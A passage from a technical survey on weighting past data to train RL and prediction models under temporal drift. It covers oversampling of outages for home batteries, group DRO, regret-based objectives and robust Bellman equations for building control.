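In one test, they refitted the last stage of models that classify school portraits, training on portraits from before 1970 and testing on later ones. Accuracy rose for ten of eleven training methods, and with ordinary training it went from 80.9% to 84.0%. The published comparison has no models refitted with equal weights, so some of the gain may have come from the refitting itself. In the other test, they predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices and updated the weights every week. Their method beat equal pooling and using only the latest ten weeks, but it did about as well as ordinary exponential weights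 (p = 0.57), so tuning one decay rate may be enough for a series like this.

The theory concerns prediction, but training on replayed exogenous data has much the same form if one treats a recorded week as a single observation and the negative return as its loss. A weighted sum of returns then corresponds to a weighted sum of losses. The second estimation method is especially easy to apply here because it does not involve a policy. An operator could use the average price, the daily spread and the cheapest hour as the statistics.

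Other assumptions fit control less well. The theorem assumes that training gets close to the best model for the chosen weights, but the Chargax agents trained on 2022 apparently fell short of the best policy even for 2022. It also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the model's parameters, but a small change to a trading policy can turn "buy" into "wait". Most importantly, it assumes that the random factors vary around a fixed long-run average, which rules out permanent changes. The midday price trough that came with solar power is a lasting change, so the modeller would have to account for it separately.

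The decay rate or window length has to be chosen using past data. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) describes a procedure that trains on h consecutive periods, validates on the next m, and then moves both windows forward one period at a time. T periods give T − h − m + 1 trials, so with three training years and two validation years, ten years of prices give six trials and five years give only one. Comparing five decay rates within each of the six training windows, with ten random seeds per rate, would take 300 training runs, or about five hours in Chargax, where a run takes about a minute.

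### Oversampling rare events

A policy may need practice with events that seldom occur in any year. Drawing them more often gives it that practice, but also makes them seem more common than they are. Suppose power cuts occur in 5% of weeks and the designer raises their share of training to 50%. To restore the true proportions while keeping the extra practice, each week's contribution to training can be multiplied by

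true share / training share

This gives a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 to weeks with power cuts and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 to the others. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a compromise that raises the weights to an exponent between 0 and 1. With an exponent of 0.5, weeks with power cuts would make up about 19% of the weighted training data.

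*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that correction is riskier for cases that are sampled less often in training than they really occur. If such a case has a very large correction weight, a batch of training data may miss it, or include it once and change the policy abruptly. The largest weight in the power-cut example is 1.9, so the risk there is small.

Designers can also leave the extra emphasis in place when they want rare events to count for more than they would in an average. In *RedLight-VLA* (2026), a driving policy learns from recordings in which rare braking and starting manoeuvres count more than steady driving. According to the paper, weights that raise the total loss also act like a larger learning rate. In all these methods the designer fixes the rule for the weights in advance, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights according to which group is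 doing worst.

### Home batteries trained on extra power cuts

In *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets*, Vemula and Gajula (2026) applied event oversampling to home batteries in Texas. A company can use the batteries to trade electricity, but a battery that has just sold its energy cannot supply its home in a power cut. Their simulator combines real market prices and county outage records with simulated homes. A power cut counts as covered if the battery meets all of the home's demand for the first five hours, or until power returns.

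Vemula and Gajula trained PPO agents on two-week episodes from Houston in 2019–2023. Half of the proposed episodes started within about three days of a recorded outage that affected more than 1% of the county's customers. They rejected episodes that overlapped the named storms they kept for testing. The agents chose how much power to trade and how much energy to hold in reserve, and received a penalty for every kilowatt-hour they failed to supply in the first five hours of an outage.

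The oversampling may have been milder than it sounds. The six Texas counties in the study had 455 outages of at least 1% over seven years, or about 11 per county per year. If outages came at random, about a third of two-week episodes would contain one without oversampling, and about two-thirds would with it. Real outages cluster in storms, so the share without oversampling is probably lower than a third.

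From ten agents with different seeds and penalties, the researchers selected one by its results for 2024. They then tested it on 2025 and on 2026 up to 15 August. The table compares it with a rule that raises the reserve when a forecast gives at least a 10% risk of a county outage. Margins are in dollars per home per year, relative to a fixed reserve of 20%:

| Houston data | Fixed reserve: coverage | Risk rule: margin | Risk rule: coverage | PPO: margin | PPO: coverage |
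|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (used for selection) | 75.0% | +10.2 | 86.5% | −26.1 | 96.3% |
| 2025 | 95.8% | +5.1 | 93.7% | −90.6 | 98.6% |
| 2026, to 15 August | – | +9.7 | – | −66.1 | – |

PPO covered the most power cuts in both years with outage data, but this protection became much more expensive. Its coverage was 21 percentage points higher than the fixed reserve's in 2024, for $26 per home, and 3 points higher in 2025, for $91 per home. The gain shrank partly because the fixed reserve already covered nearly all power cuts in 2025.

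Selection may also have made the 2024 margin look too favorable. All ten agents earned less than the fixed reserve that year. The median shortfall was $99.50, and the selected agent had the smallest. Its 2025 result is close to that median, which is what we would expect if luck had helped it in 2024. The 95% interval for its 2024 margin, from −$91 to +$58, also barely includes the 2025 figure.

The 2026 data can test trading but not backup, because the outage records end in 2025 and the simulator has no power cuts after that. PPO's lower margin in 2026 therefore includes what its caution cost in trading, but not the benefit of having backup power during an outage. The agent's inputs normally include the current share of customers without power and risk forecasts that use recent outages. If the simulator also set these outage figures to zero, the agent may have kept a smaller reserve than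 it would have in reality. Texas redesigned its real-time market in December 2025, so the 2026 prices also test the agent under new market rules, although Vemula and Gajula don't attribute any change in results to the redesign.

It is unknown whether the oversampling helped, because all 21 of the study's training runs used it. It may have made the agents too cautious. If training contains twice as many power cuts as reality and nothing corrects for this, a penalty of $5 per kilowatt-hour has about the same effect as one of $10. The selected agent kept its batteries 94% full on average, which is consistent with that, but two of the ten agents kept theirs only 11% and 20% full and covered less than a third of power cuts. Since the agents differed only in seed and penalty, an experiment on oversampling would need many seeds to distinguish its effect from chance.

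Oversampling also cannot add a combination of conditions that is missing from the training data. Between 2021 and 2025, Texas had four days with both a price of at least $1,000 per megawatt-hour and at least 250,000 customers without power. All four occurred during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, which the researchers had excluded from training. In a test on Uri, the selected agent covered 69.7% of power cuts, compared with 90.9% for the fixed reserve. Adding a rule that charged the batteries during official weather alerts raised the agent's coverage to 98.0%. This tested the agent on an unfamiliar event rather than a later year, because its training data included data from 2022 and 2023.

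### A varied mix for a pumped-storage plant

A policy trained on a narrower mixture can perform worse even on the cases the designer narrowed it for. In *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kwon and Kim (2026) simulated a 100-megawatt plant with two agents. One commits the plant to an hourly schedule a day ahead, and the other makes small adjustments every five minutes in response to real-time prices. They used two training mixtures for this second agent.

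Park and colleagues trained one version of the real-time agent on 2,000 stored schedules from the day-ahead agent, its only source of schedules in operation. They trained another version on the same schedules plus seven artificial types, including random schedules, schedules that follow prices and days with no commitments. They then scored both versions on 30 episodes of each type.

The version with the varied mix earned $260 a day more overall, and $261 a day more on the day-ahead agent's own schedules, the only ones it would receive in operation. It also did better on all seven types of schedule that left the real-time agent any choice. Park and colleagues report a sign test result of 0.008, which is the probability, (1/2)⁷, that the varied-mix version would win on all seven types if each version were equally likely to win on each.

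This p-value would be convincing if the seven results were independent, but the comparison appears to involve only one trained agent of each kind. An agent that got a lucky training run on the varied mix could win on all seven types. In another of their experiments, Park and colleagues similarly treat trained agents, not test days, as the independent samples. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would show whether the advantage is reliable.

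Park and colleagues think the artificial schedules act as a regulariser, keeping the agent from fitting its training cases too closely. The trade-off between sample size and relevance may explain how they do this. The stored schedules were exactly relevant, but there were only 2,000 of them, while the simulator could generate unlimited artificial ones. If this explanation is right, training an agent on 20,000 stored schedules should close some of the gap.

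Training and test prices came from the same artificial generator, and only the mix of schedules differed, so the experiment did not test policies on later years. The result resembles the 2022 result in Chargax, where agents trained on other years also beat those trained on the test year's prices. Both results show that matching the training data to the test conditions does not guarantee the best policy, but neither shows that adding old data always helps.

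### Training for a forecast of the future

All the mixtures so far have weights of zero or more, so they prepare a policy for some blend of past periods. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), by Chandak and colleagues, trains a policy for the next period instead. Its method, Prognosticator, estimates the return a policy would have earned in each past period, fits a trend to these returns, and extends the trend into the future. It then adjusts the policy to raise the forecast, and repeats the process. When the agent has only a log of someone else's decisions, it must estimate the past returns statistically. With exogenous data, a simulator can calculate them by replaying each period.

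With five past periods and a straight trend line fitted by least squares, the forecast is

0.8 J(π, 1) + 0.5 J(π, 2) + 0.2 J(π, 3) − 0.1 J(π, 4) − 0.4 J(π, 5)

The two oldest periods have negative weights, so training can increase the forecast by making the policy worse on old data. Suppose policy A would have earned 100 in each of the five years, and policy B would have earned 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, from oldest to latest. B never beat A, but its forecast is 110 and A's is 100. B is the better choice if it keeps improving, but not if 100 was its peak.

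In the earlier example of the growing price gap, these weights have an average age of zero, so steady drift causes no error. But they provide only 0.9 effective years, fewer than the latest year alone, and their mean squared error is 110, higher than that of every mixture in the table. If the gap grew by €6 a year instead of €2, their error would still be 110, while the best mixture in the table would have an error of 136. Extrapolation therefore works better than these mixtures when drift is fast compared with the noise, provided that the drift keeps its direction.

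Repeating the last change predicts better than assuming no further change only if successive changes are correlated strongly enough. If they have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, assuming no further change gives an error variance of σ², while repeating the last change gives 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is smaller only when ρ is above 0.5. *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?* (2026) measures this correlation in networks that evolve over time and finds values between −0.72 and 0.22. Extrapolation beat the assumption of no change only when the study divided the data into its longest periods, and even then only in some conditions. Electricity prices can also reverse sharply. Belgium's average price rose from €98 in 2021 to €245 in 2022. Extending that rise would have predicted €392 for 2023, but prices fell that year.

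Chandak and colleagues tested their method on three simulated problems, not on recorded data from later years. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, tested Chandak's method on a later month of real data. They argue that dividing a log into many periods leaves little data for estimating each return, and that a simple curve through past returns may not continue into the future. Their alternative gives extra weight to past moments that share a feature with the target date, such as the season or day of the week, and uses a second model to estimate what has changed between those moments and the target date. For a battery, this would mean training for next winter mainly on past winters.

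They trained policies to recommend videos on records from the app Kuaishou for 5 July to 4 August 2020, and estimated how well the policies would have done over the following month. The score is the time watched as a multiple of the video's length, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best method without a time model | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Trend-based training | 1.39 | 0.59 |
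| Matching by day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Matching by a feature chosen from the training data | 1.67 | 0.63 |

Trend-based training did no better than a method that ignored time. Matching scored highest, but it beat that method by only 0.19, which is less than one standard error of the difference (about 0.22 if the runs are independent). The task also involves separate recommendations, whereas a battery's action changes what it can do later. Matching by season would not have prepared a policy for 2022, because no earlier winter had such high prices. In simulations by Shimizu and colleagues, matching lost its advantage when the chosen feature explained little of the reward.

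Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, subtitled *A Reality Check*, examined a more direct form of extrapolation. They trained models on successive periods of news articles, scientific papers and images, starting each from the one before. They then tried to predict the parameters of a future model by continuing the latest change:

predicted parameters = latest parameters + α × (latest parameters − previous parameters)

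A step size α of 1 repeats the last change in full. The extrapolated models consistently did worse than the latest model. To find out why, the researchers used future data, which a real user would not have, to choose α for a news-summarising task. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A negative value moves the model back towards the older one.

Averaging the parameters of past models did not reliably help either, and no method consistently beat the latest model on all tasks. The comparisons on images and text classification also included a model trained on all data up to the present. Neither that model nor the latest one was better on every dataset, so the results do not show whether it is better to train on all past data or to favor recent data.

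These findings weaken the general case for extrapolation, but they do not directly refute trend-based training, because Madaan and colleagues extrapolated parameters while Chandak and colleagues extrapolated returns. Very different parameters can produce the same behaviour, so parameters may change erratically even when a policy's returns follow a steady trend. A direct test would train policies on the same price archive using trend-based training and exponential weights, then compare them over several later years, including at least one in which prices reversed direction.

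## Training for the worst group of past data

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) updates the training mixture as the policy learns, giving more weight to the groups that the policy currently handles worst. With past years as the groups, it looks for the policy π with the smallest value of

max over years y of L(π, y)

where L(π, y) is the policy's average loss on data from year y. A loss is any number that falls as the policy improves, such as the return with its sign reversed. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data, so a group's influence depends on how many records it has. That number can be an accident. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), for example, the groups are patients who had different combinations of medical tests, and their sizes reflect which tests doctors happened to order at the time.

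### One update, step by step

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a training algorithm that later work often builds on. It keeps a weight q for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, write out the steps of one round for a more general version. For years they become:

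1. Calculate the current policy's loss on each year.
2. Multiply each year's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, then divide by the sum so that the weights again add up to 1.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the weighted sum of the losses.

Suppose that there are three years with equal starting weights, that η is 1, and that the policy's losses are 0, 0.1 and 0.6:

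| Year | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.82 | 0.46 |

With replayed data, the simulator can now draw 46% of its episodes from year C. If the losses never changed, C's weight would reach 0.60 after two rounds and 0.99 after ten. Normally the extra training reduces the loss on C, and once another year has the highest loss, the weights shift towards it.

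The step size has to suit the scale of the losses. If the same losses were ten times as large, C's weight would jump to 0.99 in one round, and the policy would train on almost nothing else until the next update. Sagawa and colleagues found that adjusting the weights gradually was more stable than an earlier version of the algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every step.

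They also prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The proof requires a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley. Losses for neural-network policies aren't convex, so the algorithm is a heuristic for them.

### What the objective guarantees

If a policy's losses on three past years are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35, its expected loss on any blend of those years is at most 0.35, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Minimising the loss on the worst year is therefore the same as minimising it on the worst possible blend. Group DRO protects against such blends only.

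The guarantee does not cover a future year that falls outside every blend of the past years. For example, Belgian electricity prices were far higher on average in 2022 than in 2020 or 2021. No blend of those two years reaches the 2022 average, so a policy trained on them has no guarantee for 2022.

The guarantee can also fail for conditions that the archive contains. Suppose each past year had between 10 and 30 windless days, and a future year has 100. The guarantee doesn't cover that year, because no mixture of past years has more than 30 windless days a year. If the designer grouped days by weather instead of by year, the guarantee would cover a mixture with 100 windless days, provided that future windless days resembled past ones. However, some of the weather groups would contain few examples.

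Konti and colleagues extend group DRO to protect against moderate changes within each group. Their method slightly alters each training example in the way that most increases the loss, then applies group DRO to the altered data. They tested it on predicting people's incomes, with groups defined by race and income. The test data had a different mix of education levels from the training data. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with the extended method. The gain over group DRO is about the size of the reported variation between runs, and the test did not involve later years.

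### When reweighting changes the result

The guarantee concerns a policy's true average loss in each group, which training can only estimate from a sample. The difference mattered when Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to identify hair colour in celebrity portraits, where blond men were rare. When they let the networks fit the training data perfectly, group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%.

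A network that has memorised its training data has almost no loss on any group, so changing the group weights has little effect. The same could happen to a policy trained hundreds of times on the same recorded years. An operator could avoid this by calculating the weights from held-out weeks of each year, but those weeks would then influence training and could no longer serve as an independent test.

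Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with a fixed mixture that samples every group equally often. They tuned all the methods and report these accuracies on the worst group:

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal shares | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, with misleading backgrounds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

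Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with ordinary training. On the two image tasks, giving each group an equal share of the training data was enough to provide most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy, because the groups differed greatly in size. In the bird data, for instance, only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed water birds on land. Calendar years contain nearly the same number of days, so ordinary training on a price archive already uses roughly equal shares. Group DRO on years can therefore add only the smaller remaining part of the improvement.

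On the sentence task, equal shares did worse than ordinary training, while group DRO did much better. One possible reason is that no fixed mixture produces the policy with the lowest worst-case loss. Suppose one policy has losses of 0 in year A and 1 in year B, another has the reverse, and a compromise has a loss of 0.6 in both. For any weighting of the years, one of the specialised policies has an average loss of at most 0.5, so training selects it over the compromise. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind and prove that none exists when the losses are convex.

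### Years in which little could be earned

Using the negative return as the loss can make group DRO concentrate on a year that offers almost nothing to learn. In this invented example, the first row gives the return of the best policy for each year:

| | Calm year | Ordinary year | Volatile year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for that year | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Policy P | 29 | 60 | 180 |
| Policy Q | 27 | 90 | 280 |

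Group DRO on returns prefers P to Q because P's lowest return is 29 and Q's is 27. P earns 2 units more than Q in the calm year, but 30 less in the ordinary year and 100 less in the volatile one. Further training would not correct this preference, because no policy can earn more than 30 in the calm year, and that year's weight keeps growing as long as the policy earns more in the others.

Regret measures how much a policy misses:

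regret(π, y) = best achievable J in year y − J(π, y)

*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) defines regret this way for a single population, relative to the best policy in the class under consideration. Computing regret separately for each year reverses the ranking in the example. P's regrets are 1, 40 and 120, and Q's are 3, 10 and 20, so Q has a much smaller maximum. Dividing each regret by that year's best return keeps high-priced years from dominating. This also favours Q, whose maximum is 10%, compared with 40% for P.

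Switching from returns to undivided regret requires only a small change to the algorithm. The best return in a year does not depend on the policy being trained, so it adds a constant to that year's loss. This constant changes the weights on the years but not the gradient of each year's loss. Sagawa and colleagues add a similar constant, C/√n, to the loss of a group with n examples, because small groups are easier to overfit. This raised worst-group accuracy on the bird task from 84.6% to 90.5%.

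Regret is hard to measure because the best achievable return for a given year is unknown. The obvious substitute, the return of a policy retrained on that year, can be too low. In Chargax, agents trained on 2022 prices earned less on those prices than agents trained on other years. If the 2022 agents were the baseline, the other agents would have negative regret in 2022, and group DRO would reduce that year's weight even though there was still room for improvement.

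The hindsight optimum is too high a benchmark because it includes profit from price movements that no policy could have foreseen. An unpredictable year would always show high regret, so training could concentrate on it just as it did on the calm year. A practical compromise is to use the highest return that any trained policy or simple rule has achieved on held-out days of that year, and to raise this benchmark whenever a policy beats it.

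### Limiting how far the mixture can shift

Even with a suitable loss, protecting against every blend includes the extreme case of a future that repeats one bad year exactly. Mandal limits the blends to those near the mixture in the data:

max over π of [ min over p of Σ p_g A_g(π) ], subject to D(p‖d) ≤ ρ

Here d contains the groups' shares in the data, p contains the altered shares, and the radius ρ limits the distance D between them. The policy makes one decision per person, such as whether to offer job training. Its advantage in group g is

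A_g(π) = average of (2π(X) − 1) × τ(X)

where π(X) is 1 if the policy treats a person with characteristics X and 0 if it does not, and τ(X) is the expected effect of treatment. A person who would benefit by 0.2 therefore adds 0.2 if treated and subtracts 0.2 if not.

One of Mandal's three distance measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖d) = Σ p_g ln(p_g/d_g). The losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.6 from the earlier example show what the radius does when the three years have equal shares in the data:

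| Radius ρ | Worst permitted weights for A, B, C | Loss under those weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.23 |
| 0.037 | 25%, 28%, 46% | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 10%, 14%, 77% | 0.47 |
| 1.1 or more | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.60 |

A radius of 0 gives ordinary training on equal shares, and a large radius gives full group DRO. The weights at a radius of 0.037 match those after one round of the algorithm above, because the same exponential formula gives the worst blend at a given Kullback–Leibler distance. For later years, an operator could set d to weights that decline with the age of the data, so that training covers mixtures near the recent past rather than near the average of the whole archive.

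Mandal proves a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best robust one. One part of the bound comes from estimating treatment effects, and small groups can account for most of it. Replaying recorded prices largely removes this part. The other part shrinks with the square root of the sample size and grows with the number of groups. For the Kullback–Leibler version, it also contains the factor exp(ρ), where ρ is the radius. This factor is 1.5 at a radius of 0.4 and 3.0 at 1.1, so protection against more extreme blends requires more data. The bound applies to single decisions, not to sequences of linked decisions such as those made in running a battery.

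The paper's experiment tests a related method that reweights individuals rather than groups. Mandal simulated data modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, trained policies on three counties and tested them on three others. In the simulation, job training helped better-educated people more in the training counties but less-educated people more in the test counties. One version of the method, which guards against bad outcomes for the worst-off share of people, did significantly better than ordinary training in test counties such as Alameda and Butte.

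The theory does not explain this success. It allows the mix of people to change but assumes that treatment has the same effect on the same kind of person, and the simulation broke that assumption. The robust methods also did better in the training counties, where a method that maximises the average should have been hard to beat, so perhaps they mainly reduced overfitting. The experiment also changed the place, not the year, and it does not show whether limiting the shares of groups works in practice.

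### Recognising the group during operation

Group DRO uses its weights only in training, and the finished policy has no estimate of which kind of year it is in. This is a serious limitation when different years require opposite actions, for example when a price of €100 is a peak in one market and a low point in another. In *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead gave the agent a running estimate of the group.

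In their model, each episode begins with two hidden draws: first a group of similar tasks, then one task from that group. The agent starts with equal belief in every group and updates it from what it observes:

new belief in group j = belief in j × L(j) / sum over all groups i of [belief in i × L(i)]

where L(j) is the likelihood of the latest observation if the episode belongs to group j. For example, a battery policy might consider a calm market and a crisis equally likely. If the day's prices are three times as likely in a crisis, its belief in a crisis rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The policy receives this belief as an input along with the state.

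Because the estimate may be wrong, training maximises the return under the worst belief within a distance ξ of the agent's own. With ξ = 0.1, the policy would prepare for any probability of a crisis between 0.65 and 0.85. Xu and colleagues prove that this assumption is never more pessimistic about a policy than three alternatives. Suppose a policy would earn 10 or 30 in the two tasks of a calm group and 40 or 80 in the two tasks of a crisis group, all equally likely:

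| What may go wrong | Worst expected return |
|---|---|
| Belief in each group is off by up to 0.1 | 36 |
| Belief in each task is off by up to 0.1 | 32 |
| The worst group occurs | 20 |
| The worst task occurs | 10 |

These figures all describe the same policy, and they rise only because the assumed worst case becomes milder. Any practical benefit comes from training a less cautious policy. Whether that policy earns more depends on how realistic the groups are.

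Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander whose engine controls were sometimes reversed, a running robot with one failed joint, and football with different types of player. They then added errors to the likelihoods that agents used to update their beliefs. Their agents withstood these errors better than the alternatives in football and running, but results in the lander task varied widely between runs. Training was unstable in two of the three environments when agents held beliefs over individual tasks, which supports using groups.

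The groups in these experiments were not years, and the test tasks were of the same kinds as the training tasks. The experiments therefore do not cover a new year that fits none of the known groups, which could cause a problem because the agent's beliefs must still add up to 1. Suppose the latest prices had a likelihood of one in ten thousand under the crisis group and one in a million under the calm group. An agent that began with equal beliefs would become 99% certain of a crisis, when it would be more sensible to conclude that the market is unlike either group. An operator could check for this by looking at the likelihoods as well as the beliefs.

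### Group DRO for language-model reasoning

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply group DRO to reinforcement learning that trains language models to solve mathematics problems. They group the problems by how often the model has recently solved them, not by year, so a problem moves to another group as the model improves.

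Their baseline is GRPO, a method in which a model writes several answers to each problem and learns to favour those that score above the average for that problem. One of their two methods gives more weight to groups with high recent loss. The other leaves the weights alone and varies how many answers the model writes for each group, with the same total. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct:

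| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Reweighted groups | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are consistent across sizes, although Panaganti and colleagues report each run at its best checkpoint, which may inflate the results. In a smaller study on competition problems, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO on fixed problem classes, and 39.6% with their method.

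It is less clear that the improvement comes from focusing on difficult problems. In the paper's definition of the loss, the relative scores of the answers to a problem add up to zero, so at the start of an update they cancel and leave only a penalty for departing from the original model. A high loss may reflect how far the model has moved on a group of problems more than how hard those problems are. The weights also change the effective learning rate, as other forms of reweighting do. Comparing the method with randomly assigned weights of the same size would show how much the grouping contributes.

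### Tests on later years

The most direct evidence on time groups comes from older work on supervised learning, where models make predictions and do not act. In *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues adapted group DRO by dividing the training years into overlapping windows and treating each window as a group. They trained on earlier periods and tested on later ones:

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO on time windows | Difference |
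|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 79.5 | 77.1 | −2.4 |
| Land use in satellite images | 54.1 | 43.9 | −10.2 |
| Hospital readmission | 61.3 | 56.1 | −5.2 |
| Death in hospital | 72.9 | 76.9 | +4.0 |
| News categories | 70.4 | 69.5 | −0.9 |
| Research-paper categories | 45.9 | 39.1 | −6.9 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for deaths in hospital, where the score is the AUROC multiplied by 100. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Group DRO did worse on five of the six tasks. It also did worse on the same five in the worst later period, where it might have helped.

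The single gain is weak evidence because ordinary training on that task varied between its three seeds with a standard deviation of 9 points. The losses on satellite images and research papers are much larger than the standard deviations for those tasks, which were 0.3 and 1.0 points. However, Yao and colleagues trained the group method on one period after another. Several other methods trained this way also scored about 44% on the satellite images, so the order of training may explain much of that loss. It cannot explain the loss on research papers, where simply continuing to train on each new period scored 50.3%, better than ordinary training.

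Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, came closer to training with past years as groups. Their intensive-care records came from the same hospital database as the two medical tasks in *Wild-Time*. The groups were patients from 2008–2010, 2011–2013 and 2014–2016, and the test patients came from 2017–2019. The models predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. The study used 20 networks for each combination of method and outcome.

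Neither group DRO nor the other methods that used the year groups produced more robust models than ordinary training on 2008–2016. Some results were significantly better and others significantly worse, but the differences were small, at most 0.05 in AUROC. When Guo and colleagues chose these methods' settings on data from 2014–2016, they tended to pick values that barely affected training, and stronger settings did not help.

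The clinical results favour updating the training data over reweighting it. Ordinary training on data from 2008–2016 beat training on 2008–2010 alone by up to 0.049, and models trained on 2017–2019 did better still, by up to 0.071.

Group DRO may have failed on later years because its guarantee covers only blends of past years, and the later years were not such a blend. The method also ignores the order of the years. If the oldest year has the highest loss, group DRO trains mostly on that year, even though it may be the least relevant to the future. The similar sizes of the groups would have limited the benefit further. Neither study separates these explanations, but testing the same models on artificial blends of past years could. If the models succeeded on the blends and failed on the real later years, that would suggest the guarantee did not cover the later years.

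These results are a reason for caution about trading or charging policies, but they are not conclusive, because a battery controller's mistakes change its next input and a classifier's do not. The next section describes a test of a group-robust baseline on building control, using different climates rather than later years.

More recent work has tried other ways to make models robust in later periods. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* studies networks pretrained on large collections of unlabelled patient records. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) combines several models. Trained on news articles from 2012–2015, the ensemble was more accurate in each of 2016, 2017 and 2018 than every model trained with a competing objective and every model it combined. Because the comparison tests the ensemble, it does not isolate the effect of using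 years as groups. The significance test resamples the predictions for those three years 1,000 times. This measures chance differences between articles, but not how the ranking might change in a fourth year.

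## Robust objectives tested on building heating and cooling

Group DRO prepares a policy only for blends of the groups in its training data, while a robust objective also prepares it for altered environments that nobody has recorded. The designer starts from the environment in the data, called the nominal environment, and defines an uncertainty set of all environments within a chosen distance of it. Training then maximises the return in the worst environment in that set. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, tested such objectives on SustainGym's building task by changing the season and the climate, but not the year.

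### The robust Bellman equation

Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which V(s′) is the value of the next state if the agent takes the best action there:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The robust version replaces the expectation with the lowest expectation that any environment P in the uncertainty set allows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over P of E_P[V(s′)]

The minimum applies separately to each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. This lets an algorithm solve the equation one step at a time, but it also allows implausible sequences, such as weather that changes in the worst possible way every five minutes all day.

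Qu and colleagues use two kinds of uncertainty set, each with a radius ρ between 0 and 1. If P⁰ is the nominal distribution of the next state, the contamination set contains every distribution of the form

P = (1 − ρ)P⁰ + ρν

where ν can be any distribution at all. In other words, the nominal environment applies with probability 1 − ρ, and anything may happen otherwise. The total variation set contains every distribution that satisfies

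½ × sum over s′ of |P(s′) − P⁰(s′)| ≤ ρ

so it allows up to ρ of the probability to move from any outcomes to any others.

Both calculations need the lowest value of any state, which is hard to find when a neural network covers a huge number of states. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the search by assuming there is a fail state, which the agent never leaves and where it earns nothing. No state has a lower value. Qu and colleagues make the same assumption and give the example of a robot that has fallen and cannot get up.

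Suppose that an action leads to a next state worth 10 or 4 with equal probability, and that ρ is 0.1:

| | Probability of 10 | Probability of 4 | Probability of the fail state (0) | Expected next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment | 50% | 50% | 0% | 7.0 |
| Worst case, contamination | 45% | 45% | 10% | 6.3 |
| Worst case, total variation | 40% | 50% | 10% | 6.0 |

In the worst case, contamination reduces the probability of both outcomes in proportion, while total variation takes all of the probability from the better one. The two sets therefore treat risk differently. If the next state were certain to be worth 7, its worst case would be 6.3 under either set. The gamble's worst case is also 6.3 under contamination but lower under total variation, so the certain 7 ranks above the gamble only under total variation.

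### Contamination as a lower discount factor

With a fail state worth zero, the contamination version of the equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − ρ) E[V(s′)]

This is the ordinary equation with a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ) instead of γ, so the policy becomes cautious only by giving less weight to future rewards. In the building task, γ is about 0.997 per five-minute step, giving a horizon of 288 steps, or one day. A radius of ρ = 0.01 shortens the horizon to about six hours, and ρ = 0.1 shortens it to 48 minutes.

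This kind of caution could reduce a battery's profit. Even without any other discounting, a radius of 0.01 has the same effect as the discount factor that may have made the Chargax agents miss profitable trades.

Total variation cannot be reduced to a discount factor, because the worst case depends on how widely the next values vary. Trying every distribution in the set would be impossible, but an equivalent formula needs only data from the nominal environment. The worst expected value is the maximum, over all thresholds η, of

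(1 − ρ)η − E[max(η − V(s′), 0)]
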